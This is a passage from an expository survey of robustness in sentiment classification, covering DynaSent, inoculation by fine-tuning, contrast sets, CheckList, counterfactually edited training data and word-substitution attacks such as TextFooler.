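After small trials with and without prompts, Potts and colleagues used only prompts. They worried mainly that people who invent many sentences fall into habits. Many workers discovered that they could fool the model by reporting someone else's opinion and then rejecting it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of the unprompted sentences used this trick. A model trained on them could learn the pattern as a shortcut, and a test full of them would mostly measure how well a model handles that pattern.

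Prompted sentences were generally longer and closer in length to the real review sentences of Round 1. They also had a more varied vocabulary. Because longer sentences tend to contain more distinct words, the researchers compared vocabularies by repeatedly drawing 100 sentences from each group, taking five words from each sentence and counting the distinct words.

Workers rarely copied a prompt unchanged or ignored it completely. To compare each worker's sentence with its prompt, the researchers counted the characters inserted, deleted or replaced and divided by the length of the longer sentence. The results formed two clusters, one of light edits and one of extensive rewrites.

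Prompts tie the writing to the topics and style of Yelp reviews, and they don't guarantee natural text, as the sentence about a model making "a super decision" shows. Potts and colleagues kept the unprompted sentences in the training data, flagged as unprompted, but built the development and test sets from prompted sentences only. Each of these sets has 720 sentences, again balanced by label and chosen so that Model 1 scores 33.3. Estimated human performance on Round 2 is a macro F1 of 90.

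### What retraining did to the scores

Potts and colleagues scored both models on the Round 1 test set and on test data from three of the older collections. The last three columns show the change in F1 for each label.

| Test set | Model 0, macro F1 | Model 1, macro F1 | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 33.3 | 81.4 | +47.1 | +46.9 | +50.2 |
| SST | 72.2 | 72.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
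| Yelp | 79.7 | 73.1 | −7.4 | −9.5 | −2.8 |
| Amazon | 76.6 | 72.5 | −6.1 | −7.8 | +1.7 |

Almost any change of model would probably have raised the Round 1 score, as with Nie and colleagues' first-round test. On the Round 2 test, Model 0 scores 56.8 and Model 1 scores 33.3, even though Model 0 did not train on any sentences from either round.

Retraining made little difference on SST. The test score rose by 0.5 points, less than its standard error of about one point, while the score on the smaller development set fell from 71.5 to 69.1.

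The losses on Yelp and Amazon are too large to be chance, because those test sets have 25,000 and 325,000 reviews. Potts and colleagues had expected some decline, since the new sentences change the mix of labels, and suggested that it might be an unavoidable cost of improving on DynaSent. But Model 1's training data differed from Model 0's in other ways that could also have lowered these scores:

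- It contained 86% fewer Yelp reviews and 87% fewer Amazon reviews.
- It contained no two-star or four-star reviews, although about half of the negative and positive reviews in these tests have two or four stars.
- Neutral items made up 42% of it, up from 21% for Model 0. They make up about 20% of the Yelp and Amazon tests.

All of this would make Model 1 more likely to label a mildly positive or mildly negative review neutral. The F1 scores fit that explanation, since most of the drop was on positive and negative reviews, but they don't prove it. If Model 1 had instead learned a narrower idea of neutral from Round 1, it might have labeled three-star reviews positive or negative, which would lower the same scores. A confusion matrix would help distinguish between the two explanations.

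Potts and colleagues compared only the two models, so their results don't show that hard examples made the classifier worse at Yelp and Amazon reviews. A third model, trained on Model 1's data without the Round 1 sentences, would separate the effect of the hard examples from the effect of cutting the reviews. The results also don't show that hard examples made the classifier better at text from new sources, because the SST, Yelp and Amazon test sets come from sources that supplied training data to both models, and Round 1 also comes from Yelp.

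### What "neutral" means

Both models did much worse on neutral than on the other labels in SST, Yelp and Amazon, but not in DynaSent. Potts and colleagues attributed this to how the older collections define neutral. Some customers give three stars because they have no strong feelings, and others because the food was wonderful and the service was terrible. In SST, where readers supplied the labels, the middle of the scale could also mean that a reader wasn't sure what the author thought. In a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding*, Potts (2021) therefore advised caution in using three-star reviews to train a model to recognise neutral text.

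Relabelling the SST development set supports this account. Workers confirmed 83% of SST's positive labels and 84% of its negative ones, but only 19% of its neutral ones (44 of 229). Among the sentences labelled neutral in SST, all five workers labelled "Barely gets off the ground" negative and a recommendation to see a film for "its spasms of absurdist humor" positive. Only seven sentences in the whole set switched between positive and negative.

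Potts and colleagues concluded that their labels were better than SST's original ones. That seems right for examples like these, but some of the difference arises because the two groups of annotators answered different questions. SST's judges placed each phrase on a slider, where a mild opinion belongs near the middle. DynaSent's workers had to choose a category, and their instructions defined a sentence as positive if it conveyed any information about a positive attitude. A mildly favourable sentence could therefore be neutral in SST and positive in DynaSent without either label being a mistake.

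Model 1 reached an F1 of 83.5 on neutral sentences in Round 1, compared with 45 to 57 on the older tests, which also makes DynaSent's neutral label look more consistent. Some of this gap must come from filtering, though, because the Round 1 test leaves out every sentence with a mixed majority and every sentence on which fewer than four people agreed, whereas the older tests include their unclear cases. Workers also didn't always follow the definitions. All five labelled "I bought a new car and met with an accident" negative, although it reports a bad event without evaluating anything.

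The meaning of "neutral" also affects how to interpret the 47% fooling rate. Of the Round 1 training sentences whose majority label was positive, negative or neutral, 56% were neutral. Potts and colleagues printed a random sample of ten training sentences. Model 0's prediction differed from the majority label on four of them, and all four were neutral sentences it had labelled positive. One was "As a foodie, I can surely taste the difference." Ten sentences are too few for an estimate, but a model that had learned "neutral" mainly from three-star reviews would be expected to make this error, because it has seen few plain statements of fact labelled neutral, apart from short phrases in SST. Some sentences may therefore have fooled Model 0 more because the labelling convention was different than because the language was difficult.

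### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on a hard test can mean that the training data lacked certain kinds of example, or that the model is unable to learn them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell which. They expose a trained model to a small dose of the hard data, as a vaccine exposes a patient to a pathogen, and see how it responds:

1. Train a model on the original data and measure its scores on the original test and the hard test. The difference is the performance gap.
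2. Continue training on a small number of hard examples. Stop when the score on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the examples.
3. Measure both scores again, and repeat the procedure with larger doses.

There are three main outcomes:

- *The gap closes.* The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could easily learn what was missing.
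- *Neither score changes.* The hard examples have found a weakness in the model itself, which some exposure does not cure.
- *The original score falls.* The two datasets conflict in some way, whether or not the hard score improves. They may use labels in different proportions, for example, or one may have a shortcut that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues found all three when they tried the method on older neural networks. In one of their five hard tests for natural language inference, an algorithm added the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, because models tended to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. A network called ESIM closed more than 90% of the performance gap after training on 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, and still did well on the original test. Liu and colleagues concluded that the test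 had exploited an easily repaired gap in the training data. However, ESIM may just have learned to ignore the added phrase without getting better at negation in general.

By contrast, training on more examples with misspelled words barely improved the score on the hard examples and left the score on the original examples unchanged, even for a version of ESIM that took individual letters as input.

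A test of numerical reasoning showed why a rising score on hard examples can mislead. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its score on the original data fell substantially. The researchers doubted that a network had learned to reason about numbers from so few examples, so they looked for simple patterns that could predict the labels. In 35% of the examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those examples had the label neutral. Three simple rules of this kind gave an accuracy above 80%. The network had probably learned such rules, which were wrong for the original data.

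They saw a similar trade-off in question answering, where the hard test added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Training one network on 400 of these examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the original and hard tests, but its original score fell by 7%. The network could have avoided being misled by always ignoring the last sentence.

The method works poorly when one label dominates the hard data. If every answer in a hard test set is "contradiction", a model can reach a perfect score by always giving that answer, and its score on the original test set will then fall for uninteresting reasons. The result can also depend on how many hard examples are used for retraining, so Liu and colleagues tried several amounts.

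Newer encoders can show the same conflict. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* used networks that predate RoBERTa, but *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to a large version of RoBERTa on questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples raised the model's scores on altered tests but lowered them on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that follow-up work on the method has focused on natural language inference, and proposes changes to improve it for question answering.

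### Why DynaSent's models start from scratch

Potts and colleagues tried the simplest way to produce Model 1, which was to continue training Model 0 on Round 1. The resulting models were worse, mainly because they did very badly on neutral texts. To investigate, the researchers inoculated Model 0 with increasingly large random samples of Round 1 sentences. They trained on majority labels and used the score on the SST development set to decide when to stop.

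The F1 scores on Round 1 rose for all three labels as the samples grew. On the older tests, the positive and negative scores stayed high, slipping only slightly with larger samples, but the neutral score fell drastically on SST, Yelp and Amazon. This is the outcome in which the score on the original test falls. Potts and colleagues attributed the drop largely to label shift, meaning that the model unlearned the older datasets' definition of neutral as it learned DynaSent's.

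The explanation is plausible because performance fell mainly on the label whose meaning differs most between the datasets. But a change in how often each label occurs, or some shortcut in the Round 1 sentences, could also contribute. If the meaning of the label is the problem, an inoculated model should lose much less on neutral when the SST sentences are scored against the new labels than against the old ones. Potts and colleagues did not report that comparison, and with only 75 neutral sentences under the new labels, it could detect only a large difference.

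Instead, they trained a new model in each round on the old and new data together, starting from RoBERTa's pretrained weights. They say this approach is less susceptible to the problem, and the scores support this. Model 1's neutral F1 was within three points of Model 0's on the SST, Yelp and Amazon tests, although it fell from 45.4 to 40.0 on the SST development set.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the method helped. Continued training used only Round 1 sentences, so the model could lose what it had learned from the older labels, while Model 1 was trained on both old and new data throughout. Continuing from Model 0 on a mixture of the two might have worked equally well. Training a new model didn't require much computation, though. Model 0 took about 15 hours on six consumer graphics cards, and Model 1 had roughly half as much data.

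### Whether a third round appeared

Potts and colleagues planned to start a new round once a model matched the human estimates on both existing ones. Their best model at the time, which used the ELECTRA encoder, scored 83.1 on Round 1 and 70.8 on Round 2, against human estimates of 88 and 90. In his April 2021 talk, Potts said that further rounds were in progress and would cover more emotional dimensions and text other than product reviews. Kiela and colleagues had by then listed three rounds for the sentiment task, but their total of 19,975 sentences is exactly the size of Round 2, so the third round apparently had no sentences yet.

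The public dataset still has only the original two rounds. Version 1.1 only corrected identification numbers, and its description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, lists those two rounds and the relabelled SST sentences. Models have since improved enough to justify a new round. *Sentiment Analysis on DynaSent*, on Papers With Code 2, lists a macro F1 of 89 for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI.

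## Small edits to existing reviews: minimal pairs and counterfactual training data

DynaSent's workers could rewrite a prompt as heavily as they liked, so a sentence that fooled the model might differ from an ordinary one in several ways. Other researchers change as little as possible. If a classifier labels a review correctly but mislabels a copy with only two words changed, the mistake can't be explained by the topic, the length or the rest of the vocabulary, which both versions share. Researchers first used such minimal pairs to test classifiers and later to train them.

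### The Build It Break It contest

In 2017, Ettinger and colleagues ran a contest between "builders", who made sentiment classifiers, and "breakers", who tried to make them fail. The builders trained on 6,921 SST sentences, all positive or negative. The breakers studied the classifiers' predictions on 500 new sentences from film reviews. They then took sentences from another set of 500, changed each one slightly, and submitted the original and the altered version as a pair, with a label for each. An edit could change the label or preserve it. Turning "I love this movie!" into "I'm mad for this movie!" preserves it, but a classifier that treats "mad" as negative might mislabel the new sentence.

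A pair "broke" a classifier if the classifier got exactly one of the two sentences right. If it got both right, the edit had caused no trouble. If it got both wrong, the cause might be something that the two sentences have in common. Each breaker team *j* received the score

score(*j*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ × *b*ᵢⱼ/*n*ⱼ

Here *N* is the number of classifiers, *a*ᵢ is the accuracy of classifier *i* on the first 500 sentences, *n*ⱼ is the number of pairs from team *j*, and *b*ᵢⱼ is the number of those pairs that broke classifier *i*. Because of the weighting by accuracy, a team earned more for breaking a more accurate classifier than a less accurate one.

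Between 24.4% and 28.6% of the pairs broke each of the six classifiers. These percentages are hard to interpret as measures of quality, because a pair doesn't count as breaking a classifier that gets both sentences wrong. Socher and colleagues' network had the lowest average F1 on the contest sentences, 0.46, yet fewer pairs broke it than broke another classifier with an F1 of 0.49.

The two teams that relied on linguistic knowledge did best. Utrecht University scored 31.2 and Ohio State University 28.7, with edits that drew on grammar, tone and knowledge of the world. The University of Melbourne used a program to choose which words to replace, with some human checking of grammar and labels, and scored 19.3. VTeX, a company in Vilnius, used neural networks to rewrite sentences, picked 100 of the results by hand, and scored 7.5. Melbourne's pairs did as well as the two leading teams' pairs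 against one classifier, which Melbourne had built.

In one Ohio State pair, the original sentence calls a film a "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise" that is "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The team replaced "a little too willing" with "just willing enough". They labelled the original negative because "too" implies that the film overdoes it, and the edited version positive because "just willing enough" implies that it gets the amount right. Both versions contain "bizarre", "repulsive" and "weird", and all six classifiers labelled both negative.

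Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the systems could not infer the positive effect of "just willing enough". That is plausible, but a program that always answered "negative" would have produced the same result, and they acknowledged that firmer conclusions would require several pairs testing the same point. The positive label is also debatable, since a reader might still read the review of a sometimes repulsive film as negative. The breakers had labelled their own sentences, and Ettinger and colleagues found some labels questionable and recommended an outside check in future contests.

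The classifiers' predictions differed on other pairs. Utrecht edited a sentence praising a film's "staggering emotional power" to include the word "pain", without changing the correct label. Both classifiers that relied on short word sequences switched to negative, whereas three of the other four still predicted positive.

### Contrast sets for film reviews

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the creators of a dataset should edit some of its test items themselves, since they know best what the dataset is meant to test. For a text *x* they defined a contrast set as a sample from its close neighbours, with their correct labels:

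C(*x*) ⊂ {(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

Gardner and colleagues kept the distance *d* informal and let experts judge whether an edit was small. Most of the edits change the label, unlike those in a word-swap attack. Editors were told not to look at any model's predictions while they worked, because this would skew the set towards that model's quirks. In DynaSent's second round, by contrast, writers did see a model's predictions as they worked.

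Three researchers spent about 70 hours editing and checking 588 IMDb reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review. In one disappointed viewer's review, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy".

On the 488 reviews in the test set, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions. Researchers who had not written the edits labelled a sample of at least 100 pairs and scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews were not simply unclear. BERT's consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both versions right, was 77.8%. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly the share of pairs with an error, so it hardly ever got both wrong. Because the two versions have opposite labels, getting exactly one right means giving both the same label. BERT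 therefore gave the same answer to both versions in about 22% of the pairs, even though the edit had reversed the reviewer's opinion.

The drop for IMDb was one of the smallest across the ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues tested. The largest drop, 25.7 points, was on a set of questions that require arithmetic. They also pointed out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model has mastered the task, because nobody can write and label every neighbour of a text.

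### CheckList and its templates

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a practice from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program separately. Their tool, CheckList, asks users to go through a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and to write up to three kinds of test for each:

- *Minimum functionality tests* are simple sentences with known labels.
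- *Invariance tests* make an edit that should not affect the prediction, such as changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- *Directional tests* make an edit with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the prediction more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't require labelled text, because they only compare a model's predictions before and after an edit. CheckList generates the functionality tests from templates. For example, a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and every other combination of the words on the user's lists. CheckList uses RoBERTa to suggest words for these lists.

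Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, together with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the two-label version of SST. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
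| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional. | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| (a tweet with one place name changed) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

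BERT and RoBERTa had correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the SST validation sentences with a negation. The templates therefore revealed weaknesses that these averages had hidden, much as Hossain and colleagues did by separating important negations from unimportant ones. But a failure rate of 100% is less dramatic than it looks, because the sentences in each row come from only a few templates, and a classifier that misclassifies one will probably misclassify most of the others.

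CheckList also helped Microsoft's sentiment team, which already tested its models thoroughly and had its own tests for negation and emojis. In a five-hour session, the team devised about 30 new tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Some of the team's ideas were new to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as implied negation in "I wish it was good".

In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those without help averaged 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, those with the list of abilities averaged 5.5, and those who also had templates averaged 6.2. The list accounts for most of the difference, which suggests that people mainly needed ideas for what to test.

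### Edited reviews as training data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used small edits to train classifiers as well as to test them. After excluding the longest fifth of the IMDb collection, they gave 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, to workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers had to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents.

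Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% and randomly kept one per review. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Some workers swapped adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic, or turned a fact into a disappointed hope by changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that is "supposed to be fantastic".

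The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table shows accuracy for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
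| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,707 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

An SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on revised ones, and one trained on revised reviews did little better on originals. BERT's accuracy fell much less in both directions, perhaps because pretraining had exposed it to text in which the shortcuts that work on IMDb reviews fail. Replacing half of 3,400 original reviews with revisions lowered BERT's accuracy on the original test set by 1.7 points, which is close to the standard error for 488 reviews. Adding the revisions to 19,000 originals did not lower it.

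High scores on revised reviews are weak evidence for the training claim because the same workers edited the training and test reviews under the same instructions. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also tested on text from other sources. They compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 3,400 reviews, half of which were revisions.

| Test data | SVM, originals only | SVM, with revisions | BERT, originals only | BERT, with revisions |
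|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| SemEval tweets | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

They tried five kinds of classifier on these three sources, and revisions helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was a loss of 0.7 points on Amazon. The training sets were the same size, so extra data can't explain the gains.

### Why flipping the label weakens a shortcut

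Suppose that romantic films tend to get good reviews in some collection and horror films bad ones. Of 100 reviews, 40 are positive reviews of romantic films, 40 are negative reviews of horror films, and there are 10 of each other combination. A classifier can get 80% right by genre alone. An editor now reverses the opinion in every review but leaves the genre alone, because changing it isn't necessary:

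| | Positive, before | Negative, before | Positive, after adding edits | Negative, after adding edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Horror | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

After the edits, genre is useless for predicting the label. Suppose a classifier also uses opinion words. Let *y* be +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, let *x*₁ be +1 if the main opinion word is favourable and −1 otherwise, and let *x*₂ be +1 for romance and −1 for horror. Assume that *x*₁ matches the label in 90% of the original reviews and *x*₂ in 80%, independently for a given label. The averages of *x*₁*y* and *x*₂*y* are then 0.8 and 0.6. Fitting *y* by least squares as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ gives *w*₁ = 0.67 and *w*₂ = 0.28, so genre influences the prediction.

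The edit turns (*x*₁, *x*₂, *y*) into (−*x*₁, *x*₂, −*y*). The product *x*₁*y* stays the same because both factors change sign, but *x*₂*y* changes sign, so it cancels out across each pair. A new fit gives *w*₁ = 0.8 and *w*₂ = 0, and the editor did not have to know that genre was a shortcut.

When Kaushik and colleagues trained an SVM on only the original reviews, "romantic" was among the words that counted most towards a positive label and "horror" among those that counted most towards a negative one. After they trained it on both the original and edited reviews, neither word was important any more.

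The cancellation is only partial if most reviews have no edited partner. With *n* originals and *m* edits, the average of *x*₂*y* is multiplied by (*n* − *m*)/(*n* + *m*). For 19,000 originals and 1,707 edits, this factor is 0.84, so most of the shortcut remains. That may be why the SVM reached only 76.2% on revised reviews with this mixture, compared with 87.3% when every original had a partner.

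### What the editors leave unchanged

By the same algebra, an edit cancels every feature that the editor leaves alone, even those that indicate the reviewer's opinion. If an editor turns "The plot dragged, and I hated it" into "The plot dragged, but I loved it", the word "dragged" appears once with each label. A classifier trained on many such pairs would learn to ignore the word, and would then have no evidence for classifying a review that says only that the plot dragged.

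Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed this problem in a linear model. Its features are either robust, meaning that their relation to the label is the same everywhere, or spurious, meaning that it can change. If the edits change all the robust features to values typical of the opposite label, the fitted classifier ignores the spurious features and performs as well as possible. If the edits change only some of the robust features, the classifier ignores the unedited robust features as well as the spurious ones. Joshi and He proved that when the edited features carry too little of the information about the label, the classifier does worse than one trained without any edits.

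They then looked for the effect in natural language inference, sorting edits by type. A RoBERTa model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79% on new insertions, compared with 75% for a model trained on the same number of unedited examples. But training only on insertions made the model worse on other types of edit. It scored 68% on edits that replaced words, against 75% for the model trained on unedited examples, and 55% on edits involving negation, against 69%.

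Varying the edits is part of the remedy. When Joshi and He used more types of edit but kept the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose on inference data from other sources. The problem may be smaller for film reviews than for single sentences, because a reviewer usually expresses an opinion in several places and an editor has to change many of them to keep the review coherent.

Even so, one revision covers only some of the possible changes. Kaushik and colleagues compared the positions that the two workers had changed in each review. On average, both workers had changed only about a quarter of the positions that either had changed, and about a sixth in the longest reviews. The researchers used only one revision, but keeping both would have covered more features without any more editing.

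### Whether unedited data would do as well

Editing takes time that people could spend on writing or labelling new examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared edited with new examples for natural language inference. They trained one RoBERTa model on 1,700 original examples and 6,600 edits of them, and another on 8,300 unedited examples. On inference data from other sources, the model trained with edits did no better than the one trained without them, though it did beat a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

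One reason may be that edits repeat most of the original text. The set with edits contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the unedited set. The model trained with edits also did worse than both of the others on the "and false is not true" test, which Liu and colleagues had also used. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing association between negation words and contradiction. Joshi and He confirmed that such words were even more concentrated among contradictions in the edited data than in the originals.

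Huang and colleagues cited earlier work in which writing a new inference example took about as long as editing an old one. Assuming this held, they saw no obvious reason to collect edits as training data. They still recommended edited examples for testing, where the aim is to find gaps rather than cover the language efficiently.

These results conflict with the gains on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter. Differences in task and model may partly explain the conflict. With the same edited inference data, Joshi and He found a difference of +0.5 points for BERT and −3.8 for RoBERTa, which had more pretraining. BERT was the strongest model in the sentiment experiments, so the gain there may be smaller for a newer encoder that has already learned the same features from other text.

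Cost is a stronger objection to edited data for sentiment than for inference, because star ratings supply labels for free. The 1,707 revisions took about 140 hours of work and cost about $1,100, whereas the other original reviews in the collection cost nothing. On original reviews, BERT scored 93.2% when trained on 19,000 originals and 88.5% when trained on the balanced set of 3,400. On revised reviews, it scored 88.3% with the 19,000 originals and 95.1% with the balanced set. The comparisons on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter involved only the two sets of 3,400 reviews, so they don't show whether a team with a fixed budget should pay for edits or use more unedited reviews.

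It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from pairing. The revisions may help partly because crowdworkers write differently from IMDb reviewers, which adds variety. The language does differ enough that BERT could distinguish original reviews from revised ones with 77% accuracy. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) tested whether a classifier needs both members of each pair or only the new language in the revisions.

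### Edits written by language models

Language models have made edits cheap, which weakens the objection about cost. They can also make larger changes than crowdworkers who must keep edits minimal. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) tried these looser rewrites of sentences from IMDb reviews as training data for RoBERTa, alongside crowdworkers' edits and automatic swaps of words for their antonyms. *CORE* (2022) also aimed for variety, by retrieving relevant text from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews and using it to guide the edit.

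The main difficulty is that the new label may be wrong. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues had five open models from the Qwen and Llama families rewrite SST sentences to reverse their sentiment, using two prompting methods. One successful edit changed "Allows us to hope", at the start of a sentence about a director, to "Dashes any hope". People then labelled 45 edited sentences for each combination of model and method, and agreed that the sentiment had flipped in only 42% to 73% of them. These samples are small, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points, but even at the highest rate, more than a quarter of the edits had the wrong label.

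Such errors are especially harmful in paired data. If an edit leaves the opinion intact but the label flips anyway, the pair cancels the opinion word's correlation with the label, just as a good edit cancels the genre's. In the two-feature example, if 58% of the edits fail in this way, the average of *x*₁*y* over all the reviews falls from 0.8 to 0.34.

Checking the labels with a model was not a reliable substitute for checking them with people. Most of the judge models counted more successful flips in the SST edits than people did. The larger Llama model rated about 86% of its own edits as successful, while people rated 42% as successful. Wang and colleagues got the most reliable judgements from models that were from a different family than the generator and had not been fine-tuned on the task. But even the best judge differed from the human figure by an average of 23 points across their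 three tasks, and they concluded that people should stay involved. The generators date from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes on sentences as simple as these.

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) shows how much the quality of the edits can matter. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the label concerns one aspect of a product or service, such as the food at a restaurant. These were the accuracy on the ordinary test and the score on pairs of original and edited texts, by training data:

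| Training data | Ordinary test | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| With word-list edits | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| With edits from a plain prompt | 87.6 | 68.7 |
| With validated edits | 88.4 | 74.6 |

Compared with a plain prompt, validation added about six points on edited pairs but less than one point on ordinary text. *Macro* (2026) reports that the quality of edits also mattered for topic classification, where one method of generating them lowered accuracy on both datasets and a better one raised it.

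*SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to reverse the sentiment of each training sentence by changing a few words, then trains the network to push its vectors for the two versions apart. This directly uses the pairing, which is lost when a classifier treats the original and the edit as unrelated examples.

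## Perturbations found by algorithm, and training against them

In a perturbation attack, a program searches for a small edit to a text that makes the classifier err. The program can try hundreds of edits in under a minute, while a person needs several minutes to edit one film review. It is fast enough to run on every text in a test set, but nobody checks whether the original label still fits the edited text.

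### What an attack searches for

An attack starts with a text *x* and its correct label *y*. It also needs a set B(*x*) of allowed versions of the text, all of which should deserve the label *y*. The set includes *x* itself. The attack searches it for the version on which the loss L of the classifier *f* is highest:

*x*\* = argmax L(*f*(*x*′), *y*) over all *x*′ in B(*x*)

In practice, the search usually stops at the first version that the classifier mislabels.

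Researchers define B(*x*) in different ways. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) admits any text that a similarity function scores above a threshold. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lists at most eight near-synonyms for each word in advance and allows every combination. Under the second definition, the median IMDb review has 10³¹ versions. Each word with eight substitutes multiplies the total by nine, so about 33 such words are enough to reach that number. No program can try them all, so an attack needs a shortcut.

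The method for finding perturbations depends on what the attacker can see. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the predicted labels and probabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the network's weights and can calculate which changes would raise the loss most.

### A search on one short review

TextFooler, the black-box attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, looks for the words that matter most and replaces them one at a time. One of their examples is the negative review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The search has four steps, illustrated here with invented probabilities:

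1. *Rank the words.* TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If deleting "contrived" lowers it from 0.95 to 0.70, the word scores 0.25. If a deletion flips the label, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the wrong label. The program skips common words such as "the".
2. *Propose synonyms.* For the highest-scoring word, it collects up to 50 words with similar vectors. These vectors come from a collection that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
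3. *Filter them.* It drops candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a separate sentence encoder.
4. *Query the classifier.* It tries each remaining candidate in the sentence. If any of them flips the label, it keeps the one that best preserves the meaning, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and moves on to the next word.

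In the published result, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" flipped the label given by an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had used a slower search modelled on natural selection. Their program makes 60 copies of a review, each with one word replaced, and scores each copy by the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. It then picks pairs of copies, favouring high scorers, and combines each pair by choosing words at random from the two. It replaces one more word in each new copy and repeats the process for up to 20 generations, changing at most 20% of the review's words. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The program replaced each "terrible" with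 "horrific" or "horrifying" and, elsewhere in the review, "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The LSTM had given the original a 78% probability of being negative, but gave the altered version a 60% probability of being positive.

This search fooled the LSTM on 97% of 1,000 IMDb reviews that it had classified correctly. TextFooler achieved similar results with fewer changes:

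| Classifier and test data | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 89.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| BERT, IMDb | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| BERT, single sentences from film reviews | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 |

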